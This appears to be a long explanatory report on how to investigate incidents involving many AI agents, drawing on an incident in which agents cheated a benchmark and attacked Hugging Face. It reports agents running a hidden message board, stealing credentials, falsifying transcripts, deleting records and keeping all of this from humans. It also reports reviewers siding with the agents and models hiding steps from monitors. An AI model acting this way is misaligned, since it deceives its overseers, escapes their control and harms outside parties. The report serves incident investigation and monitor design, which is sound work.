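Investigators can trace messages to their source even in a very large incident. Greenblatt describes a random sample of 100 messages from the board that agents used during the attack on Hugging Face. An AI model searched the transcripts and found the exact action behind 93 of them and linked six more to a particular agent. In a separate analysis, the investigators counted a message as read only if the agent engaged with it. That rule suits a study of collaboration, but it is too strict for detecting contamination, since an agent can pick up a detail without commenting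 on it.

A trace can show that a route existed, but it can't rule out unlogged routes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also communicated outside the main board. For example, they requested web pages with invented names that a shared cache then stored, and they left files on external services. The investigators believe these channels carried a small minority of the messages. One sign of an unlogged route is a specific detail that appears in a report without any source in the agent's transcript.

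Transcripts can also have gaps. When the software reset an agent's working environment, the agent lost its memory of recent work, and the same period went missing from the transcript. One agent later found messages on the board that it had sent but did not remember. An agent in this position could mistake its own earlier claim for another agent's and treat it as confirmation.

Checking for borrowing also requires accurate times to establish the order of events. The Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Stretches with many known times were also overrepresented in the test. In the deleted-table example, the database agent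 posted its message six minutes after the deletion, so an error of a few minutes could make it look as if the support agent knew about the script first.

Finally, someone may have altered the records. In one falsified transcript from the incident, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents had to prepare this in steps that remained visible, so an investigator can search for the preparation as well as for odd outputs. Agents also tried to delete or edit messages on the board. Greenblatt saw no attempt succeed but could not rule out that one had, because OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, only after agents had gained administrator rights over the system by 19 July.

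### Checking whether the agent could have observed it

An investigator can check whether an agent could have observed a detail by looking at its permissions, the files and logs it opened, the output it received and the hours it was running. If the billing agent had no permission to read the database's activity log, and none of its own commands returned the deletion entry, it did not observe who ran the script, even if it now reports having done so. It must have read the claim somewhere, inferred it or guessed it.

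The investigator should check the output as well as the command, in case the software cut the text off before the relevant line. The investigator should also check when the agent started work. An agent that started at 03:00 could read a record of the deletion, but it could not have watched logins fail at 02:14.

This test is much better at ruling out that an agent observed a detail than at proving that it did. The support agent might have had access to the activity log all night and still have taken the detail about the script from the message. The test also works better for specific details, such as the number of deleted rows, than for vague ones that an agent could have guessed.

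### Looking for shared errors

Textual critics, who study old manuscripts, have long faced a similar problem. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, and most of the authors' originals no longer exist. Critics therefore compare the surviving copies to work out which ones descend from the same earlier copy. They pay most attention to shared mistakes. Two manuscripts with the same correct word may each have inherited it from the original by a separate route, but two with the same strange mistake probably inherited it from a common source, because two scribes would seldom invent it separately.

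Suppose the database's log shows 48,210 deleted rows, but the database agent's message and the support agent's report both give 42,810. Suppose also, for illustration, that an agent that copied the message would repeat this number nine times in ten, while an agent that read the log would make the same error once in a thousand. The shared error would be 900 times as likely if the support agent copied the message as if it read the log. If both reports gave the correct number, copying and careful reading would explain the match about equally well.

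The principle has exceptions. Scribes made some easy mistakes independently, such as skipping from one line to another that ended with the same word. Some scribes also compared several copies as they worked, so their manuscripts combine mistakes from different sources. Agents that read both a message and a summary can combine mistakes from both in the same way, which is another reason to test each detail separately.

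A shared error is weaker evidence of copying between AI agents than between scribes, because models often make the same mistakes independently. The investigator can measure how often this happens by giving the log to 20 new copies of the model that have seen no messages. If several of them also report 42,810 rows, the shared error is weak evidence of copying. If none does, copying becomes much more likely.

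Even then, the match does not show who copied whom. Both agents may instead have relied on a third source, such as a dashboard that displayed the wrong number. The investigator has to use the exposure record and the times to determine what happened.

A shared oddity is weaker evidence of copying if it is useful, because several agents could have thought of it independently. Agents in the Hugging Face incident began their messages with "zz". Copying probably explains much of this, but the usual tool for reading the board sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix also put messages at the top. Agents themselves may be unreliable judges of whether they influenced each other. According to Greenblatt, the agent that started the board believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how much its own messages had inspired them.

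### Re-running the agent without the other report

An investigator can test a message's influence directly by changing it in a copy of the agent's saved context and asking the agent for its account again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes this kind of test as a standard of evidence for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The investigator would restart the agent from a frozen state with the item removed, replaced or attributed to another source, and normally repeat the runs.

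Changing the context at one point is better than re-running the whole task, because later steps in a re-run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds everything before a chosen decision fixed and compares repeated answers from the original and edited contexts.

In the deleted-table example, the investigator wants to know whether the support agent took the cleanup script from the 02:20 message. The investigator copies the context saved before the agent's first account, disables the agent's tools, and asks the same open question 20 times with the message present and 20 times without it. In this invented result, the script appears in 18 of the answers with the message and 3 of the answers without it.

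The message raises the rate from 15% to 90%, a difference of 75 percentage points. With twenty runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 46 to 87 points. If the message had no influence, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments. The investigator can conclude that the message strongly influences what the agent reports.

If the agent's actual first account mentioned the script, there is roughly an 83% chance that it did so because of the message. About 3 of the 18 mentions would probably have occurred without the message, which leaves 15, or 83%, that depended on it. This estimate assumes that the message never discourages the agent from mentioning the script.

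None of this means that the claim about the script is false, only that the support agent's report adds no evidence for it.

An agent influenced by a message may not have copied from it. The message may have prompted the agent to reread its own records, as the database log did in the second accounts, so the investigator should check whether the detail appears in the agent's own command outputs.

The three answers that mention a script even without the message also need checking. The agent probably guessed if they only suggest that some cleanup job might be to blame, but if they include the script's name, the context must still contain it somewhere. For example, the agent may have written "cleanup script deleted the table, warn customers" in its own notes at 02:30, and that line would remain if only the message were removed. Cutting the context off at 02:19 removes every such trace, but also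 everything the agent observed afterwards. It is usually worth trying both methods.

### Altering one harmless detail

The investigator can alter the message instead of removing it, by changing a detail that doesn't affect its meaning, such as the script's name from "clean_sessions" to "tidy_sessions". This in effect plants the kind of shared error that textual critics look for. No other record contains the new name, so if the agent's answers repeat it, the agent must have taken it from the message.

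If the agent still gives the original name in its answers, it has another source for it. If it gives no name, the test is uninformative. The investigator should make such changes only in copies of the agent that have no tools, because a live agent might act on the false name. The investigator should also replace the old name wherever the agent's notes repeat the message. Otherwise, the agent may notice the contradiction and comment on that instead.

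### Finding out what a change altered

Removing a message removes a claim, but it also shortens the context and leaves the agent unaware that the database agent was investigating. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates such effects in an experiment on how messages influence agents' choices. It replays the same decision with the partner's real message, with no message, and with a meaningless message in the same format. Other versions present the partner's words as the agent's own, or the agent's words as the partner's.

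The table applies some of these controls to the support agent, again with invented numbers.

| Version of the 02:20 message | Answers that mention the script | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18 of 20 | Starting point for the comparisons |
| Removed | 3 of 20 | Overall influence of the message |
| Replaced with an unrelated message from the database agent | 4 of 20 | Whether any message from this sender would have the same effect |
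| Script's name altered | 17 of 20, of which 16 use the altered name | Whether the agent takes the name from the message |
| Same text from an unnamed sender | 12 of 20 | Whether the agent relies on who sent the message |

The replacement message can itself change the agent's answers. For example, "No problems with the database tonight" gives the agent evidence against a deletion, so a message about the office calendar would be safer. The agent might also suspect that somebody had edited its records if a later message makes no sense without the original, such as a reply from the support agent saying "Thanks, I'll tell customers about the script".

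Small edits to the evidence can fail to change what a model does, as Anthropic found when it investigated incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stood down.

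Someone who tried only the milder edits might have concluded that the model behaved the same whether or not the systems were real. Investigators should therefore try edits of different strengths, and read the model's reasoning to see whether it noticed them. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with the attack significantly less often when clues were added that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic at first relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, but later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When investigators asked Mythos 5 about its actions, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. An agent's explanation of where it got a detail deserves similar caution.

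A message can also seem to have no influence because another source contains the same detail. The billing agent read about the script in both the coordinator's summary and its question. Suppose the agent mentions the script in 19 of 20 re-runs with both items, 19 of 20 with only one of them, whichever it is, and 1 of 20 with neither. Removing just one item doesn't change the count, but together they account for nearly every mention.

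To find such overlaps, the investigator has to remove items in combination. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two items, the summary's Shapley value is the average of its effect when the question is present (0 points) and when it is absent (90 points), so the summary gets 45 points, as does the question. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, notes that the calculation can also reveal events that have an effect only in combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added item, so investigators with long exposure records have to sample the combinations or test related items as a group. *Causal Agent Replay* validated its method on artificial cases with known causes, which is weaker support than a test on real incidents would be.

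### Random variation and missing models

A single pair of re-runs can mislead. If the true rates were 90% with the message and 15% without it, nearly a quarter of such pairs would show no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. Smaller effects need more runs. In the table, the script appears in 18 answers when the database agent is named as the sender and in 12 when no sender is named, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The investigator would need more re-runs before concluding that the sender's name matters. Fixing the number of runs and the rule for counting a mention beforehand also helps, because an investigator who keeps trying edits will eventually find one that appears to work.

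An agent's behaviour in the real incident is only one way it might have acted. One of the models in Anthropic's investigation stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from the transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the re-runs, so its restraint may have been luck. Likewise, if an agent's first account leaves out the script, the message may still have influenced the agent.

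The investigator also has to show that the restored copy behaves like the original agent. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes two ways to do this. The first is to repeat the run with the same random choices and check that the unedited copy produces the same output, but this may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. The second is to compare how often the restored and live agents show a given behavior, and require the rates to agree within a margin set in advance. The paper also calls for a check that the test could detect a real effect. For the support agent, the investigator could add a message with an obvious, specific claim and confirm that the answers change.

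Investigators sometimes cannot re-run a model. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face incident and restricted access to it, so Greenblatt's team could read its transcripts but could not question it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and to see complete transcripts or environments. Without that access, an investigator can still trace the detail, check what the agent could observe and look for shared errors. If both copying and independent observation remain plausible after these checks, the investigator should record the detail's source as unresolved and not count the detail as corroboration.

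## Keeping reviewers and monitors separate

An investigator can take every agent's account separately and still reach a contaminated conclusion, because the people and models who review the evidence can pick up ideas from each other or from the agents. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before the log may interpret the log to fit the explanation. If two reviewers discuss a transcript before judging it, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate judgements. Medical researchers guard against this kind of influence in many clinical trials by not telling the clinicians who assess patients which treatment each patient received.

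The most detailed case involving AI reviewers is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence and described the agents' mistakes.

### The attack and the false belief behind it

On 7 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, the "flag", as proof. According to Greenblatt, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

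OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all downloaded software through the same internal server. Agents looking there for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board on the server and asked for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

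Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read in the benchmark's paper that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got the flag. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder told it that the scorer was strict. The new agent then organised hundreds of agents to find ways to fool the supposed check. All these agents agreed about the scorer, but their belief came from published descriptions of the benchmark and from each other, and none of them had observed the scorer OpenAI was using.

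The attack grew out of this search. Some agents hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. One found working login credentials on 10 July and a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers the next morning. Most agents on the board then joined in, and about 700 took part in all. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

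None of the agents is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company therefore can't count on agents to report each other, and needs monitors that work separately from them.

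### Finding out which evidence was missing

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both researchers at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that had only done other work on the board could be missing. To measure the gap, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about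 the attack and traced a quarter. The investigators and OpenAI concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of every agent in the tests that had mentioned the board's address during the week of the incident. The investigators repeated the check with a new sample of 100 messages and traced all but one to an agent. They could not match a few of the traced messages to an exact action, mostly because the transcripts did not cover the relevant periods. They estimated that the agents in the new set had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts recorded slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

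The additional transcripts changed the investigators' understanding of the incident. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published after the investigation, Cotra explained that the team had seen agents issue holds and vetoes but could not tell whether these had any effect or were play-acting until they followed whole projects from one agent to the next. The investigators also concluded from the fuller record that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, whereas early press coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions.

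An investigator can use the same check whenever two sets of records should match. In the deleted-table example, the investigator could pick messages at random from the shared channel and search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. If no transcript contains that action, the records are missing an agent or part of a transcript, and reviewers who agree about the remaining evidence may all be wrong for the same reason.

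### How the AI reviewers went wrong

The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to find passages in the transcripts for people to read. These agents often directed large groups of other agents. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models.

Some of their errors were basic. One agent left a lot of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered transcripts, and a later search specifically for them still missed those of the agent that had started the board.

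The investigators checked some of this work by hand, but the passages were hard to understand out of context, and the analyses were long and often did not highlight the most important findings. An AI agent had also usually chosen which passages the investigators read, so they could catch a mistaken description of a passage more easily than they could notice that an important passage had been left out.

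GPT-5.6 Sol also often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change in a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reviewer that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then asked a second AI reviewer to look at the same behaviour. It was even more lenient and suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the agent under review might have believed the project's owner had too. But many agents on the board were taking part in the attack, so their approval did not excuse the deception, and by relying on it the second reviewer accepted the standards of the group it was supposed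 to judge.

The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer had lied, but the second reviewer wasn't independent because it commented on the first one's verdict. Anyone who treated the two verdicts as independent evidence would have become more confident in a misleading account. A second opinion is more useful if the reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided and answers an open question, such as "What did this agent do, and did it mislead anyone?"

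The choice of model made the problem worse. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was reviewing copies of itself. The other 95% or so were instances of an unreleased research model, which Cotra's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, described as a version of Sol trained to be more persistent. If he is right, the reviewer was closely related to nearly every agent it judged.

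Greenblatt also warns that reading the transcripts might have made a reviewer more inclined to collude with the agents in them. The team found no specific case of a reviewer lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. Cotra called the method "completely not robust" to a reviewer that deliberately held back the worst findings.

The investigators used AI reviewers anyway because they could not otherwise have studied so much material in the time available. They improved the results somewhat by changing the reviewers' instructions, but they still believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. For a smaller incident, such as a deleted table involving five agents, people may be able to read all the important records themselves.

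### Complaints about scope and access

Critics argued that the investigation was too narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer only seven questions. They did not examine the use of similar message boards during training since May, or how agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They also did not study whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. Some critics considered these the most important questions.

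The investigators' access was limited too. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier listed what outside investigators need, including staff interviews and searches of the training data, and estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but it could not run the main model or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. Critics also objected to the team's use of a model that had taken part in the attack.

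Others questioned whether the investigation was independent at all, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and could refuse to invite the team back. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text discloses. The investigators stand by those conclusions, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

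OpenAI made the investigation more complete by inviting the team back twice and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The critics still have a point, because a company can influence reviewers through its choice of records and questions even if every record is genuine. An investigation report should state who selected the evidence, what they left out and who could change the text before publication.

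### Judging an answer with and without its peers

The Hugging Face investigators' experience can't show how much other agents' opinions affect a reviewer, because they did not compare reviewers under controlled conditions. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured this directly in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They had four small open models answer questions alone, then again after seeing answers attributed to six named people. AI judges rated each second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the attributed answers and once with them in view. The rated answer was identical both times, so any consistent difference in ratings came from what the judge had seen.

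The researchers used a statistical model in which a judge's rating depends on this score:

*α*(*θ* − *β*) + *γd*

Here *θ* is the quality of the answer, *β* is how strict the judge is, and *α* is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The term *γd* applies only when the judge has seen the six people's answers. The value of *d* is +1 if all six were right, 0 if three were right, and −1 if all six were wrong. A judge with a positive *γ* tends to raise its rating after seeing six right answers and lower it after seeing six wrong ones. A judge with a negative *γ* does the opposite.

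On a set of questions about common misconceptions, *γ* was 0.64 for a Mistral model and almost zero for a Qwen model. It was negative for the other four judges (a Gemma model, a Llama model, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini), meaning that seeing six wrong answers tended to raise their ratings. This may be because the rated answer often repeated the wrong claim, which looked more plausible to a judge that had seen six people make it. But the statistical model doesn't account for whether an answer agreed with the six people, so the result can't confirm this explanation.

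The judges moved in opposite directions, so an investigator can't correct for the influence by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Guerra and colleagues suggest having a judge rate an answer blind, then showing it the other agents' answers and reporting whether the rating changes. The second step is worth keeping because the agents' exchange may contain useful information as well as social pressure.

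Blind ratings also had problems. The four open judges agreed only weakly, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They also had trouble recognising correct answers, rating 73.3% of them 4 or 5. This rose to 97.5% when the judges could also see the official answer, and the average gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

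In an incident, the closest thing to an official answer is a log that the agents could not change. By analogy, reviewers should check an agent's report against that log rather than judge it by how convincing it sounds. The experiment used invented peers and mostly small models, so its figures may not apply to a stronger reviewer reading a real transcript.

### Pooling separate audits

Reviewers that work separately can find things that one reviewer would miss. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of this kind of review, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of colleagues who did not know the goal to investigate. Human auditors can do this test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start again in a new context any number of times.

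Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, reports that a single AI auditor playing the same game found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The auditor often fixated on an early hypothesis, as a reviewer can after reading someone else's theory. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

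A simple majority vote would not explain this improvement, because a majority will usually miss the right goal if only about one auditor in eight finds it. If ten auditors worked independently and each had a 13% chance, at least one would find the goal about 75% of the time. The agent that combines the findings would still have to recognise that goal as the best-supported answer, which is difficult when few auditors report it. An investigator should therefore keep each reviewer's evidence as well as its verdict, so that a finding supported by one good log entry isn't lost among several confident guesses.

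*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) found a similar benefit on a different task. Its auditors looked for models that had been given harmful extra training, and could inspect the training data and question the models. With a threshold strict enough to produce no false alarms, a single auditor detected 5.6% of the harmful models, while pooled audits detected 49.4%. With a 5% false alarm rate, the difference was much smaller, with 40.4% detected by a single auditor and 55.8% by pooled audits. Pooling probably helped mainly by evening out the variation in scores from single audits, because one unusually high score for a harmless model can force the threshold up.

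Pooling won't remove an error that every auditor makes. According to the paper, combining audits could also amplify poor reasoning, although its pooled results were better. Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop and to test its auditors, which may have made them look better than they would on a new problem. In both papers, researchers planted the problems in the models they tested, and real ones may be harder to find.

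Reviewers can also compare their verdicts after recording them. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents checked factual claims separately, and each then reviewed another agent's verdict alongside its own. The revised verdicts were more accurate than those the reviewed agent had reached alone, whether the reviewer was the stronger or the weaker agent. *DeepFact* concludes that the reviewers were limited more by the available evidence than by their skill at weighing it. An investigator may therefore gain more by giving a second reviewer additional records than by asking it to reread the same ones.

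### Rules for an investigation

These findings suggest a sequence of steps for reviewers. Researchers have tested parts of it, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on an AI incident.

Each reviewer should begin with the raw records and submit a verdict before reading any agent's explanation. In the deleted-table example, the deployment agent might say that its script only removes expired sessions. A reviewer who reads this first may look for signs of an accident and pay less attention to a command that names the customer table. The verdict should include what happened, which entries support that conclusion and how sure the reviewer is. Software should lock the verdict once the reviewer submits it.

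The reviewer can then read the agent's reasoning, messages and explanation, and record any change of mind and the reason for it. This second reading is necessary because raw records can also be misleading. Cotra noted that in the Hugging Face case, the investigators recognised altered records because the agents had written about them in their reasoning.

Explanations written for a reviewer need particular care. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) reports on 1,601 monitored runs in which AI agents did research at Anthropic. The study excluded 2.4% of them for cheating. In some of these, the agent had concealed a rule-breaking step so that an automated reviewer would approve its method. A reviewer may catch this by comparing the method's description with the code.

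Reviewers should also record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Where possible, the investigator should split the evidence among the reviewers so that they can't all misread the same log line. The table shows one way to do this.

| Reviewer | Reads first | Reads after storing a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First AI model | Database's activity log | Database agent's report and messages |
| Second AI model, from another company | Deployment server's command log and the login records | Deployment agent's explanation |
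| Third AI model | Records of failed logins and the error messages customers received | Support agent's and billing agent's reports |
| Person | Random sample of entries from all these records | All three verdicts and the reasons for them |

The drawback of splitting the evidence is that no single reviewer can see the whole incident. The first model may attribute the table's deletion to the deployment agent, while only the second has evidence that an engineer was using the same account. Somebody has to combine the findings afterwards, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they matched messages to transcripts. The stored verdicts then show which conclusions the reviewers reached separately and which depended on combining the findings.

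Reviewing models should differ from each other and from the agents they review. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that checks a company's purchases. A hidden instruction in the text it reads stops it from reporting a problem. A reviewer from the same model family would tend to obey the same instruction. The paper gives such a review its lowest grade for independence, the same grade as self-review, even if a human audit team is also involved.

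Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a problem only 1% of the time, but if they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. Models from different companies still share many errors, so using a second company's model reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The paper's protocol does not count reviewers as independent when their model families are unknown. An investigator should do the same when a supplier won't disclose which model its reviewing product uses.

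Finally, people should check a random sample of the AI reviewers' work against the raw records. The sample has to include transcripts in which the reviewers found nothing, because reading only the flagged passages can't reveal what they missed. If a reviewer misjudged 5% of the transcripts, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of its mistakes about 95% of the time. If it misjudged only one transcript in 500, the same sample would include a mistake only about 11% of the time, so people should also read every transcript that is central to the conclusion, such as those of the deployment agent and the database agent.

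### Rules for routine monitoring

A monitor has less time than an investigator, since it may have to stop a command before it runs. It can still judge the command twice, first seeing only the command and the agent's task, and then with the agent's explanation added. If the command looks dangerous the first time and harmless the second, the explanation changed the result, and a person should check whether the explanation is true. The company can have the software pause the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a production table, based on the first judgement alone, though this will cause some unnecessary interruptions.

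Monitors should send their alerts to a store that other monitors and the monitored agents can't read. Suppose one monitor posts "deployment agent deleted customer table" in a shared channel, and four others read it and raise the same alarm. The person on duty would see five alarms that all rest on one monitor's observation. The alert should still go immediately to that person and any automatic safeguard so they can stop the damage.

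Each monitor should also start with a new context for each agent or job. A monitor that follows the same agents for days accumulates their messages and justifications, and it may come to accept their view of what is normal, as the second reviewer did in the Hugging Face case. No experiment described here has tested how quickly this happens. But a monitor with a new context can miss a plan that unfolds slowly. To catch such plans, the company can give a separate monitor the records of many agents over a longer period, without the first monitors' verdicts. This monitor can also more easily notice agents working together, which may not be obvious from any one transcript.

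The company should use a different model for monitoring than for the work. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, in future, the team would be very concerned about monitors colluding with the agents they watch. A different model may be less likely to collude, but the company should test the monitor by mixing transcripts with known violations into its ordinary work. In some of these transcripts, the agent should give a persuasive excuse or mention that other agents approved. If the monitor catches the plain violations but misses those with an excuse, it is relying too much on what agents write about themselves.

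## How much weight agreement deserves

Once an investigator knows which details each agent observed, copied or might have copied, they still have to decide how much weight the remaining agreement deserves. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives a way to calculate this. It takes how probable a claim seemed beforehand and updates that with each report's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Applying the rule to agents' incident reports is an inference from the mathematics, and the numbers given below for the deleted table are invented.

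### Three independent reports

Suppose that before reading any report, the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the deployment agent ran the script that deleted the customer table. An agent that has read the database's activity log would name the deployment agent 80% of the time if it ran the script and 10% of the time if it did not. A report naming the deployment agent therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

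The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. One report multiplies the odds by 8, giving odds of 2, or a probability of 67%. Three independent reports give odds of 0.25 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 128, or a probability of 99%.

In the example, however, the support agent and the billing agent only repeated the database agent's claim, so each of their reports has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.67. An investigator who multiplied all three ratios would calculate less than a 1% chance of blaming the wrong agent, when the chance is actually 33%.

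The chance of a false report matters more than the chance of a true one. Suppose a report includes the script's exact name and the minute it ran, and an agent would make that exact error only 1% of the time. The ratio is then 80, and a single report raises the probability to 0.95, slightly more than two independent reports with a ratio of 8 do. By contrast, an agent that always reported a true claim would raise the ratio only from 8 to 10. An investigator could estimate both rates by running copies of the agent on logs from practice incidents with known causes, though real logs may be harder to read.

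If an agent has read the log and does not name the deployment agent, its silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. If the database agent names the deployment agent and a second reader of the log does not, the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.67 to 0.31. Counting only the agents that agree therefore makes a claim look stronger than it is.

### Allowing for copying

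An agent may have read both the log and another agent's message about it. Suppose that each later agent simply repeats the first agent's claim with probability *c*, and otherwise reports what it found in the log. The likelihood ratio of its report is then

[*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)] / [*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)]

The *c* appears on both sides because an agent that copies will repeat the claim whether it is true or false. If *c* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.55 = 1.64. Two such reports after the database agent's give odds of 2 × 1.64 × 1.64 = 5.4, or a probability of 0.84. One independent report in their place would give 0.94.

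Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If *c* is only 0.1, the ratio falls from 8 to 4.3, because false reports from the log are rare and copying quickly becomes their main cause. An investigator can estimate *c* by re-running the agent with and without the message. If the agent makes the report in 90% of runs with the message and 15% without it, as the support agent did, *c* is about 0.88. For an agent that had also read the log, that value would reduce the ratio to 1.09.

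Disagreement keeps its value as evidence even when an agent has read the message. An agent that read it but still didn't name the deployment agent can't have copied, so *c* cancels out and the ratio is 0.22, the same as without the message. An investigator should therefore pay particular attention to an agent that read a colleague's claim, checked the log and reported something else. The calculation assumes that reading a message can only push an agent towards agreeing with it.

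### The limit set by a common source

Agents that never exchange a message can still repeat the same false log entry. Suppose a claim is false, and let *s* be the probability that all the agents report it anyway because their common source is wrong. The probability that they all report a false claim is then at least *s*, and the probability that they all report a true one is at most 1. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/*s*, however many agents there are. If *s* is 0.05, the limit is 20, so their agreement can raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to at most 83%.

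The table shows how the probability changes as more agents name the deployment agent.

| Reports | All independent | Later agents copy half the time | All read one log, *s* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.77 | At most 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | At most 0.83 |
| 10 | Over 0.999 | 0.99 | At most 0.83 |

When agents copy each other, each extra report adds less support for a claim, but enough reports can still be convincing because each agent has some chance of reporting what it found for itself. Extra reports add no support if they all rely on the same source.

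The value of *s*, the chance of a wrong entry given that the deployment agent did not delete the table, is easy to underestimate. It may be high even if the log attributes only one command in a thousand to the wrong user. If the agent did not delete the table, somebody else did, and an engineer using the agent's account is one of the likelier explanations. If that would be the explanation half the time, *s* is 0.5, the limit is 2, and no number of agents reading the log can raise the probability above 33%.

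A second record can raise the limit, so one agent reading it can add more evidence than any number of agents rereading the first. Suppose *s* is 0.05 and, when the first record is wrong, the deployment server's own command log would contain the same error only one time in ten. The chance that both records are wrong is then 0.005, the limit rises to 200, and the highest possible probability rises from 0.83 to 0.98.

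### Counting correlated judges

Agents can also make the same mistake without any message or false log, because developers train them in similar ways. Statisticians express the cost of such shared errors as an effective number of reports, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much statistical information as the correlated ones. For *n* reports with a mean error correlation of *ρ*, it is

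*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

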